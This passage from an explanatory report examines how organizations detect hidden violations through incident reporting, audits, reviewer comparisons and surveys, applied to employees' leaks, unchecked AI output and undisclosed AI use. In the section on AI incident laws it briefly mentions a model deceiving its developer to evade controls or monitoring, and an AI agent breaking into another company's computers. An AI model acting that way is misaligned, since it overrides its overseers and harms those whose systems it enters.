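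When staff didn't report an event, it was usually because nobody had made a visible mistake, the harm was an expected side effect, or it happened all the time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and a fall happens at a definite moment, while a catheter infection is common and develops over days. Citing a source without reading it is more like the infection, because people routinely skip the check and nothing visibly goes wrong.

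The administrators were guessing what their staff had thought about events two years earlier. They may also have missed some old reports, so the true capture rate could be a little higher than 14 percent.

### A second look at hospitals

The HHS inspector general repeated the study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reported more encouraging results, but the two studies counted different things.

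| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40, by incident reporting | 94, by incident reporting or other surveillance |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 35 percent of the later harm events and missed 49 percent. The investigators couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16 percent. Hospitals found most of the captured events by reviewing medical records or using software that monitors patients in real time. Hospitals evidently learn of more harm than they used to, but these figures don't show that their staff report more of it.

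The main obstacle was still recognizing harm. Staff didn't regard 46 percent of the unreported events as harm, and they couldn't distinguish another 20 percent from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Hospitals also defined reportable events differently, so one might want a report of an event that another would ignore.

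Hospitals must by law also report some harm to an outside authority. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 events that hospitals knew about. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Confusion about the rules probably explains part of the underreporting. For example, one hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient already had it on arrival, but the inspector general's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

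In the earlier sample, state rules required hospitals to report 35 events, and they reported 3. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* found that most of the other 32 never entered the hospitals' own systems, so the hospitals had failed to identify the harm rather than decided to conceal it. A legal duty to report therefore does little in an organization that can't find its own incidents, and one that finds them may still misjudge which ones the law covers.

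### How aviation gets people to report themselves

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots about the incident, but the industry had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

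The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program the following spring. It offered to waive some penalties for people who reported incidents promptly. But aviation workers were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

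FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the bargain. NASA removes the names and sends the part of the form that identifies the reporter back as a receipt. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still find that the person broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if the reporter can show that

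- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years, and
- the reporter sent the form within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

These conditions limit how much the waiver weakens deterrence. Someone who breaks a rule by accident wasn't weighing the penalty beforehand, so waiving it removes little deterrence. The five-year condition also keeps a careless pilot from relying on the waiver repeatedly.

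An employer could offer the same terms for AI violations. An analyst who realizes that a recent upload contained client data could report it promptly without fear of dismissal, and the company might still be able to have the file deleted. The terms would work less well for unchecked output and hidden AI use, because those violations are usually deliberate. A waiver that covered deliberate violations would encourage people to break the rules and then avoid punishment by reporting themselves.

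### Two million reports and no rate

Two ASRS analysts read each report within five working days. They select some for detailed coding, phone the reporter if anything is unclear, and then destroy the original. ASRS's analysts are current or former aviation professionals with more than 600 years of combined experience, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. ASRS has no authority to fix hazards, so when a report describes one, the analysts alert whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, they sent an alert about two aviation charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. Anyone using both charts could notice the discrepancy, but an official would have had to know which two to compare.

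The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and its analysts had sent over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

The number of reports sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. Even with steady traffic, the number depends on who has heard of ASRS, how serious they think an incident was and whether they want protection from a penalty. Several people may also report the same event.

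People can interpret either a rise or a fall in the number of incident reports as good news. NASA called the surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication" of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a smaller aviation program in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF says the drop could reflect better safety, but acknowledges that people may simply have been reporting less.

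*ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports submitted to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA advises against using them to work out distributions or trends but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. The National Research Council suggests sample surveys for estimating rates. Surveys also reach pilots who had nothing to report, who must be counted when calculating a rate.

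### Databases of AI incidents

Three public collections try to do something similar for AI, but they depend mainly on journalists where ASRS depends on people who were there.

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, holds well over a thousand incidents. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. Most of the supporting documents are news articles. Stanford University's AI Index counts 233 incidents from the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Like ASRS's totals, these counts can't be read as rates.

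The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event and classifies them. The monitor covers incidents that led to harm and hazards that plausibly could have. The third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. It gathers no reports of its own, so anything missing from the database is also missing from the tracker. Adding up the three collections' totals would count many events more than once.

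News coverage captures car crashes and deepfakes of politicians reasonably well, but leaks, unchecked AI output and undisclosed AI use seldom reach the press unless a prominent person or firm is responsible. An accurate document written with undisclosed AI help may not meet the definition of an incident even if someone reports it.

The databases also tend to record violations after somebody else has found them. KPMG's faulty report is in the AI Incident Database and PwC's are in the OECD's monitor, but GPTZero had already found the errors in both cases. The database entry came too late to help an overseer at KPMG prevent the problem, though overseers at other firms could learn from it that consultants' case studies need checking with the organizations they describe.

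### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Companies that build the most powerful AI models can no longer decide entirely for themselves what to disclose. The thresholds in the table refer to the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model, a rough measure of how powerful it is.

| Law | Applies from | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
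| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers of similar models, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, specifies the last deadline in days. A signatory has two days to send a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

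California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers

- tampering with or theft of a model's internal parameters, if this causes death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk (on the scale set in the act's whistleblower rules),
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

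If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident would probably count only if it met the last condition.

Deciding whether that condition is met takes judgment, and the developer decides first. Some hospitals misjudged a much easier question, whether an infection began before or after admission. A company also can't report deception it never notices. The EU code allows for this by suggesting that developers look for incidents involving their models in media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, though that may lead them back to the same journalists.

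There is little evidence so far of how well these laws work. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the SB 53 reports and must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. Secrecy may encourage a company to be frank about a security flaw, but a rival with the same flaw may never hear about it. ASRS, by contrast, protects reporters by removing their names and then publishes many of the reports.

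None of these three laws would require a consulting firm to report an analyst who pasted sales figures into a chatbot or cited a book that doesn't exist. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer by requiring an organization to notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A file of patient names in an unapproved chatbot might qualify, but a client's sales figures would not. Because the deadline starts only once the organization knows of a breach, it doesn't help the organization discover one.

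### How a poor detector can still give a good warning

A reporting system that captures very few events can still be very good at discovering that a kind of event exists. Suppose a new chatbot feature makes uploaded files visible to strangers, and it exposes one employee's upload at each of 200 firms. If each exposure has a 3 percent chance of being reported, a firm that sees only its own reports has a 3 percent chance of hearing about its leak. An organization that collects reports from all 200 firms can expect about six, and has a 94 percent chance of receiving at least three. Three similar reports should be enough to start an investigation. Once the investigators know what the feature does, they can warn all 200 firms, and each can search its own logs.

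The strongest reason to have incident reporting systems is that one firm's reports can warn others, which is what TWA's pilots needed in 1974. But firms then have to share reports that make them look bad. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* warns that organizations may be tempted to suppress such reports, and that whatever a company keeps to itself is lost to the rest of its industry. Law firms and consultancies would also need someone to send the reports to. A professional regulator can punish the people it wants to hear from, as the FAA could, so a university or a trade association might do better.

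Pooling reports doesn't help if everybody misses the same problem. If the upload looks harmless to all 200 employees, the chance of a report is close to zero at each firm, and the pooled system may still receive none. Nurses across the country saw catheter infections and mostly didn't think of them as something to report. HHS OIG recommended a list of potentially reportable events for this reason. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators it interviewed had a list of events that staff were required to report. An employer's rules on AI could include such a list, with entries such as "citations sent out unread", but it could only cover problems that somebody already knows about.

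Reports also need competent readers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can have experts read 10,000 reports a month because it has a permanent staff and federal funding. A compliance officer with other duties could not read that many.

On this evidence, an overseer shouldn't rely on incident reports to find most violations. They are more useful for explaining violations and helping people recognize the next one. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that they valued staff reports mainly because someone who was there can describe the circumstances and likely causes in more detail than other methods provide. A single report can be enough to show people what to look for. If one employee reports that a link copied from ChatGPT contained a tag revealing its source, the firm can search all its documents for the same tag, including those whose authors would never have filed a report.

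## Audits: how much they miss and when they work

Audits don't depend on anyone coming forward, because the auditor chooses which work to examine. But an audit can still miss most of what is wrong, as happened when New York City checked whether employers were complying with its law on AI hiring tools.

Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

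New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors also phoned the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

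Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations. The department's lack of AI expertise explains only part of the gap. It had a formal enforcement workbook but didn't use it, and it could have asked the city's technology office for help with possible violations but didn't. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the hiring tools.

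### Why applicants rarely complain

The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants usually learn from an employer's notice that it uses such software. When an employer illegally gives no notice, applicants are therefore unlikely to find out that they have something to report.

Notices were rare. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study from the law's first months, in which 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the students found 14 bias audits and 12 notices. Many found the search frustrating, even though they knew what to look for and most applicants would not.

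A missing notice doesn't prove a violation. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can conclude that the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, breaking the law, or not using such a tool.

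The researchers suspected that employers were publishing favorable audits and withholding the others, since a published finding of bias could invite a lawsuit. A company's lawyers might prefer to risk the fine, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Even a perfect review of the 32 published audits would have missed every employer that should have published one and didn't. To catch them, the department would have needed a list of companies that use hiring software, whether or not they had published an audit.

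### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The audit example in the theory section assumed that an expert recognizes 80 percent of the violations they examine. An overseer rarely knows that figure, but can estimate it by having two people review the same work independently. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

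Suppose one reviewer finds *n*₁ violations, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* violations appear on both lists. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one reviewer finds 20 violations and a second finds 15, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The second reviewer caught a quarter of the 20 violations the first had found. If the second reviewer also caught a quarter of all violations, the 15 they found are a quarter of 60. Together the reviewers found 30 different violations, so about 30 remain unfound. The overseer can work this out without expertise, as long as they can tell when two entries describe the same violation.

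The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If the reviewers had shared 3 violations instead of 5, the estimate would have been 100, and if they had shared 7, it would have been 43. New York's two reviews can't support an estimate because one of them found only one problem.

A more serious error arises when both reviewers notice the same easy cases. Suppose a set of reports contains 20 obvious violations and 180 subtle ones, and each reviewer catches 80 percent of the obvious ones and 5 percent of the subtle ones. Each will find about 25 violations, and they will have about 13 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 47, when the true number is 200. A large overlap may therefore show only that the reviewers have the same blind spots, not that the review was thorough. Shared blind spots are especially likely between two lawyers with the same training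 or two copies of the same AI model.

The formula can also overestimate the number of violations. If one reviewer looks mainly for false citations and the other mainly for confidential data, their lists will barely overlap even if both are good at their jobs. False alarms also reduce the overlap, because two reviewers seldom make the same mistaken accusation, so an overseer should have someone confirm the violations on each list before using the formula.

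### Comparing examiners who see different cases

Reviewing everything twice is expensive and sometimes impossible. Officials at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice to see what the first examiner missed. But the IRS can compare examiners who work on similar tax returns.

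Suppose three examiners each receive the same number of randomly chosen returns and find an average of $600, $400 and $200 of unreported income per return, respectively. Apart from chance, the three sets have the same true average, so the examiners must differ in how much they detect. If the best examiner finds everything, the true average is $600, and the three together have found two-thirds of the unreported income. If the best examiner also misses some, the true average is higher.

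The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed this idea into a general method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), which is named after it. He had already studied more than a thousand safety inspections of nuclear reactors in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), allowing for missed violations and differences among inspectors. The method estimates two equations together. One predicts how much people break the rule, and the other predicts how much of this the examiner detects. Examiners don't need to receive identical cases, because the equations can adjust for differences such as a taxpayer's income or the complexity of a return.

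In *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection*, Feinstein (1991) used intensive IRS audits of returns from 1982 and 1985 to estimate that the average examiner detected about half of unreported income. The amount found depended at least as much on who examined the return as on the filer's characteristics. Feinstein advised caution about the 50 percent figure because it is statistically difficult to distinguish a dishonest taxpayer with a poor examiner from a fairly honest one with a good examiner. He also assumed that examiners never claim to find evasion where there is none.

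The IRS now uses the method in its official estimates. Its examiners' findings alone imply that individuals underreported their taxes by $145 billion a year in 2014–2016, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). Adjusting for what examiners missed raises the estimate to $278 billion. For people who run their own unincorporated businesses, the adjustment raises it from $34 billion to $80 billion.

Nobody knows whether the adjusted figures are too high or too low. They could be too low because the method estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, which leaves out anything that every examiner misses. They could be too high if an examiner who seems unusually sharp is making false accusations, because the adjustment would then raise the estimates for everyone else's cases. GAO found that the IRS had made little use of the results to improve its audits, and that officials in the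 division whose examiners conduct the audits had never heard of the method.

An employer could make a simple version of this comparison by assigning reports to reviewers at random. If one reviewer finds false citations in 8 percent of reports and another in 1 percent, someone should recheck the reports the second reviewer passed. If reviewers chose their own reports, the comparison would be unreliable, because the one who finds fewer false citations may be picking easier reports.

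### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

ACFE's figures on how often auditors find fraud cover only detected cases. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many cases went undetected.

Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies when the scandal at its client Enron destroyed its reputation in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and the companies' own boards were suspicious too. The researchers counted misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 but had begun before the end of November 2001, too early for the new scrutiny to have deterred it.

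If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and if the extra scrutiny exposed everything they had done, the usual detection rate is

share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, the researchers counted companies that had to correct their published accounts for more than clerical errors. Their results imply that about 14.4 percent of the 353 former Andersen clients and 4.9 percent of the 2,404 other companies had to do so. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a detection rate of 34 percent.

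For securities fraud that auditors brought to light, the rate was 29 percent, although this rests on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate at 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. Two other measures of misconduct, which include kinds that a new auditor is less likely to expose, gave 47 and 52 percent. The researchers estimate that about one large public company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year. (As in their earlier study, these are alleged frauds.)

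The method would fail if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients. The researchers compared its clients with other companies on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They also repeated the calculation for 2004 to 2006, after the suspicion had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

The other assumption, that all the misconduct came out, is less plausible. Some Andersen partners took their clients with them to new firms, and they may have been reluctant to expose their own mistakes. If some misconduct stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is even lower than a third. But the estimate could also be too low, because a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting an accounting choice that a calmer one would have accepted, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was.

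Large public companies get far more scrutiny than an ordinary office. If everyone who watches them still misses about two-thirds of the misconduct, a manager who spot-checks a few reports a month shouldn't assume that a clean result means much.

### An experiment on village roads

Audits can prevent violations as well as find them, and the best way to measure prevention is to assign audits at random. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, did this in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money, typically around $8,800. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance that the national audit agency would audit them. Before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

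Olken needed a measure of theft that relied on neither the villages' accounts nor the auditors. After construction, his engineers dug ten holes in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. The team then compared the cost of building the road with what the village claimed to have spent to see how much money was missing. To measure how much sand normally blows away and how much gravel sinks into the ground, they also built four short test roads where they knew nobody had stolen anything.

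In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 percent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages where an audit was certain. For road spending alone, a difference this large would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time if audits had no effect, but including culverts and retaining walls gave a similar result with stronger statistical evidence. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors ordered, because villages that were audited only after construction improved as much as villages that were also audited during it.

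Almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for in villages that were guaranteed an audit. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, which are embarrassing but don't prove theft. Officials had more to fear from an audit if they faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit cut the missing share to about 6 percent in those villages.

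Villages that auditors scored higher for paperwork had less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the road's construction did not reliably predict theft. This is encouraging for overseers without technical expertise, since anyone can learn to check receipts. But once people know that auditors score the paperwork, they may improve it and keep stealing.

Officials were already hiding theft where it was hard to detect. They reported accurate prices, which an auditor can check by phoning a supplier, but exaggerated the quantities of materials, which are buried in the road. Audited villages also gave more jobs on the project to officials' relatives. The auditors didn't examine who got the jobs, so officials may have hired relatives to make up for stealing less.

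Olken also tested supervision by villagers. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but on average neither measure reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount.

The invitations did reduce missing wages. Workers know what they earned and lose money if an official pockets part of it, but nobody in particular loses when the road contains too little gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their own supporters. Relying on affected people to report violations evidently also requires a reporting route that the suspects don't control.

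A later analysis suggests that villagers' participation had a larger effect in some villages than the averages show. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but had no effect where an audit was coming. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. An employer that introduces audits should therefore check whether staff stop reporting problems.

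### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Unlike Indonesia's government auditors, many auditors work for the organization they audit, as New York's bias auditors do. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The auditors had technical training and risked disqualification if they filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

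Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors paid by factories often made up their pollution readings. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but when engineers from independent colleges took the same measurement, 59 percent of their readings exceeded it. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost up to 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

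At about half of the 473 factories in their experiment, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so factories couldn't choose lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. The independent engineers returned unannounced to re-check a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

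False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of all pollution readings to roughly 5 percent. The factories then cut their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some false reporting continued, as the particulate readings that fell just below the legal limit show:

| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Usual system | New system |
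|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported more pollution when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each would be weak alone. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could still invent readings, and re-checks wouldn't help much if factories could keep hiring the most lenient auditors.

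Re-checking is particularly useful to an overseer who can't do the auditor's job. A regulator with no training in chemistry can see that one person reported 140 and another measured 260. The engineers still needed expertise, and they had to be honest. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these factories, so they had no clients to please.

### When the auditor needs a specialist

Financial auditors regularly come across figures they can't judge alone, such as the value of an oil field or the future cost of a pension plan. International Standard on Auditing 620, which many countries follow, sets rules for using experts in these cases. The auditor must assess whether the expert is competent and objective, and must understand the field well enough to define the task and judge whether the expert did it adequately. Judging the work includes considering whether the expert's methods and assumptions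 are reasonable and whether the data are accurate. The auditor remains solely responsible for the final opinion. The rules for auditing US public companies are similar.

A non-specialist can perform some of these duties. An auditor can find out whether the expert has a financial interest in the oil company, or whether the production figures in the valuation match the company's records. Judging the geologist's assumptions is much harder, because the auditor faces Goldman's problem of how a novice can evaluate an expert. Under the standard, the auditor is still responsible for that judgment.

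The low rate at which auditors detect fraud suggests that they miss a lot, but it covers all their work, so it can't show how well they use specialists. A small IRS trial gives a better idea of what specialists add. Two groups of examiners independently looked for possible problems in the same tax returns, all from people with incomes above $30 million. One group normally audits the very wealthy, and the other conducts the agency's general research audits. According to GAO, initial results showed that the two groups generally picked out different issues.

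The two groups' lists had little in common, which suggests that each group missed issues the other could see. The examiners were only choosing issues to investigate, so the trial doesn't show how many of those issues were real. The trial also reveals a weakness in the IRS's estimate of undetected evasion. Comparing general examiners with one another won't uncover a tax scheme that none of them recognizes, however many returns they examine.

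An auditor also has to recognize when a question needs a specialist. New York's hiring-law reviewers could have consulted technical staff elsewhere in the city government but didn't. If a rule required consultation for certain kinds of work, such as any audit of a statistical model, reviewers wouldn't have to recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

### Auditing how an office uses AI

Of the three AI violations, unchecked output is most like the pollution readings. When an employee certifies that they have checked a report's sources, a second person can look up a random sample of them. The firm should choose that person, since an employee who picks their own reviewer has the same advantage as a factory that picks its own auditor. Reviewers from another office would be better still, because close colleagues who review one another's work have reason to be lenient.

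Re-checking is less likely to expose an employee who skips checking citations than one who invents pollution readings, because unchecked citations are usually right and invented readings are usually wrong. Suppose a firm re-checks 20 percent of reports, and an employee certifies every report without checking anything. If 5 percent of the reports contain a false citation, each report has a 1 percent chance of exposing the employee, and over 100 reports the chance is 63 percent. If a better AI model cuts the share of faulty reports to 0.5 percent, the chance over 100 reports falls to about 10 percent, even though the employee still checks nothing and the firm re-checks just as many reports.

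Planted violations avoid this problem. If the firm inserts a false citation into 5 percent of drafts before employees check them, an employee who never checks has a 99 percent chance of passing at least one false citation over 100 reports, however accurate the AI model is. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar proposal from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varies enough by itself. A firm that plants errors must keep a list of them and remove any that employees miss before the report goes to a client.

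The hard part of auditing for leaks is getting an independent record to compare with what employees say. Tax data show how much such a record can matter. According to GAO, Americans misreport about 1 percent of their income when employers, banks or others also report most of it to the IRS, but about 55 percent when there is little or no such reporting. Reporting may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of income differ in other ways, and people with cash businesses may be unusually tempted to cheat. Network logs could provide a similar record of uploads to chatbots on company devices. An auditor could ask employees which client files they had shared with an AI tool and compare a random sample of the answers with the logs, if the company has not yet deleted them.

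Olken could detect missing gravel because each village had to account for all the money it had received, so theft showed up as a difference between the accounts and the road. When an employee photographs a confidential file with their own phone, no such record exists, and nothing is missing because the original is still there.

Hidden AI use is difficult to audit for a similar reason. Drafts and editing histories may show how someone wrote a report, but a person can retype a chatbot's answer, and a missing chat log doesn't rule out AI use because they may have used a private account.

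Many organizations lack a list of their AI uses from which an auditor could draw a sample, even when nobody is trying to hide those uses. New York City still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relies on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city says its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but an auditor who samples from that report cannot pick a tool that an agency left out.

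## Surveys and detection tests: hidden AI use and false citations

An auditor can't sample uses of AI that nobody has listed, but an employer can ask its staff about them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including 32,352 who had jobs. Among employees who used AI at work, 57 percent said they had hidden their use of it or presented AI-generated content as their own. KPMG helped pay for the survey, but a University of Melbourne team carried it out independently.

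### What employees admit

The 57 percent figure combines two questions, which asked how often employees had avoided revealing that they used AI and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. On one question 55 percent gave an answer other than "never", and on the other 61 percent did, so the combined figure looks like an average, and at least 61 percent must have done one or both. The 57 percent also includes everyone who answered "rarely".

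| What employees who use AI said they had done | At least once | Only rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI use or presented its output as their own (two questions) | 55% and 61% | 16% and 19% | 39% and 42% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 24% | 42% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 14% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 44% | 13% | 31% |
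| Seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately | 63% | 20% | 43% |

The first column of figures matters most for leaks, because uploading one client file can do serious harm. The last column gives a better idea of how many people habitually hide their AI use.

Neither question about hiding AI use mentioned a rule. Some of the people who presented AI text as their own must have worked for employers who didn't mind, so the survey doesn't show that 57 percent broke a disclosure rule. The question about breaking policies comes closer to measuring violations, but employees can answer it accurately only if they know the policies, and 56 percent said they had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

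Among employees who said their employer had banned generative AI, 67 percent admitted to violations such as uploading company data, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided AI use and 33 percent where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. Another explanation is that people can't admit to breaking a policy their employer doesn't have. Employers with the most sensitive data also have the most reason to ban generative AI, and their staff have more such data to upload.

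The survey was anonymous, but the researchers warn that some people may still have given answers that made them look good. Randomized response can reduce this bias. Asked whether they have hidden their AI use, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70 percent say "yes", about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 20 points come from the half who tossed tails, so about 40 percent of that half have hidden their AI use. A "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone, because it may only mean heads. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3 for a direct question. An employer surveying its own staff might accept the larger margin, since employees have more to fear from their employer than from a university.

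The survey is also two years old, and more people now use AI and can either hide or disclose it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in a Law360 Pulse survey in the summer of 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Summer associates evidently now find it easy to admit that they use AI, though the figures don't show how many told the partner who received the work.

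### The penalty for being honest

Employees who hide their AI use because they expect colleagues to think less of them may be right. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI at work. Participants who evaluated descriptions of employees did rate the AI users that way.

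In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that participants trusted people less when those people disclosed that they had used AI. Trust fell even when disclosure was mandatory. It fell more when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

As with other violations, whether employees benefit from hiding AI use depends on the chance of being caught. If an employee would lose twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing, hiding is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. An overseer can encourage disclosure without detecting anything, by being less harsh on people who disclose their AI use. But the overseer then can't assume their work is worse because they disclosed.

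### Human readers as detectors

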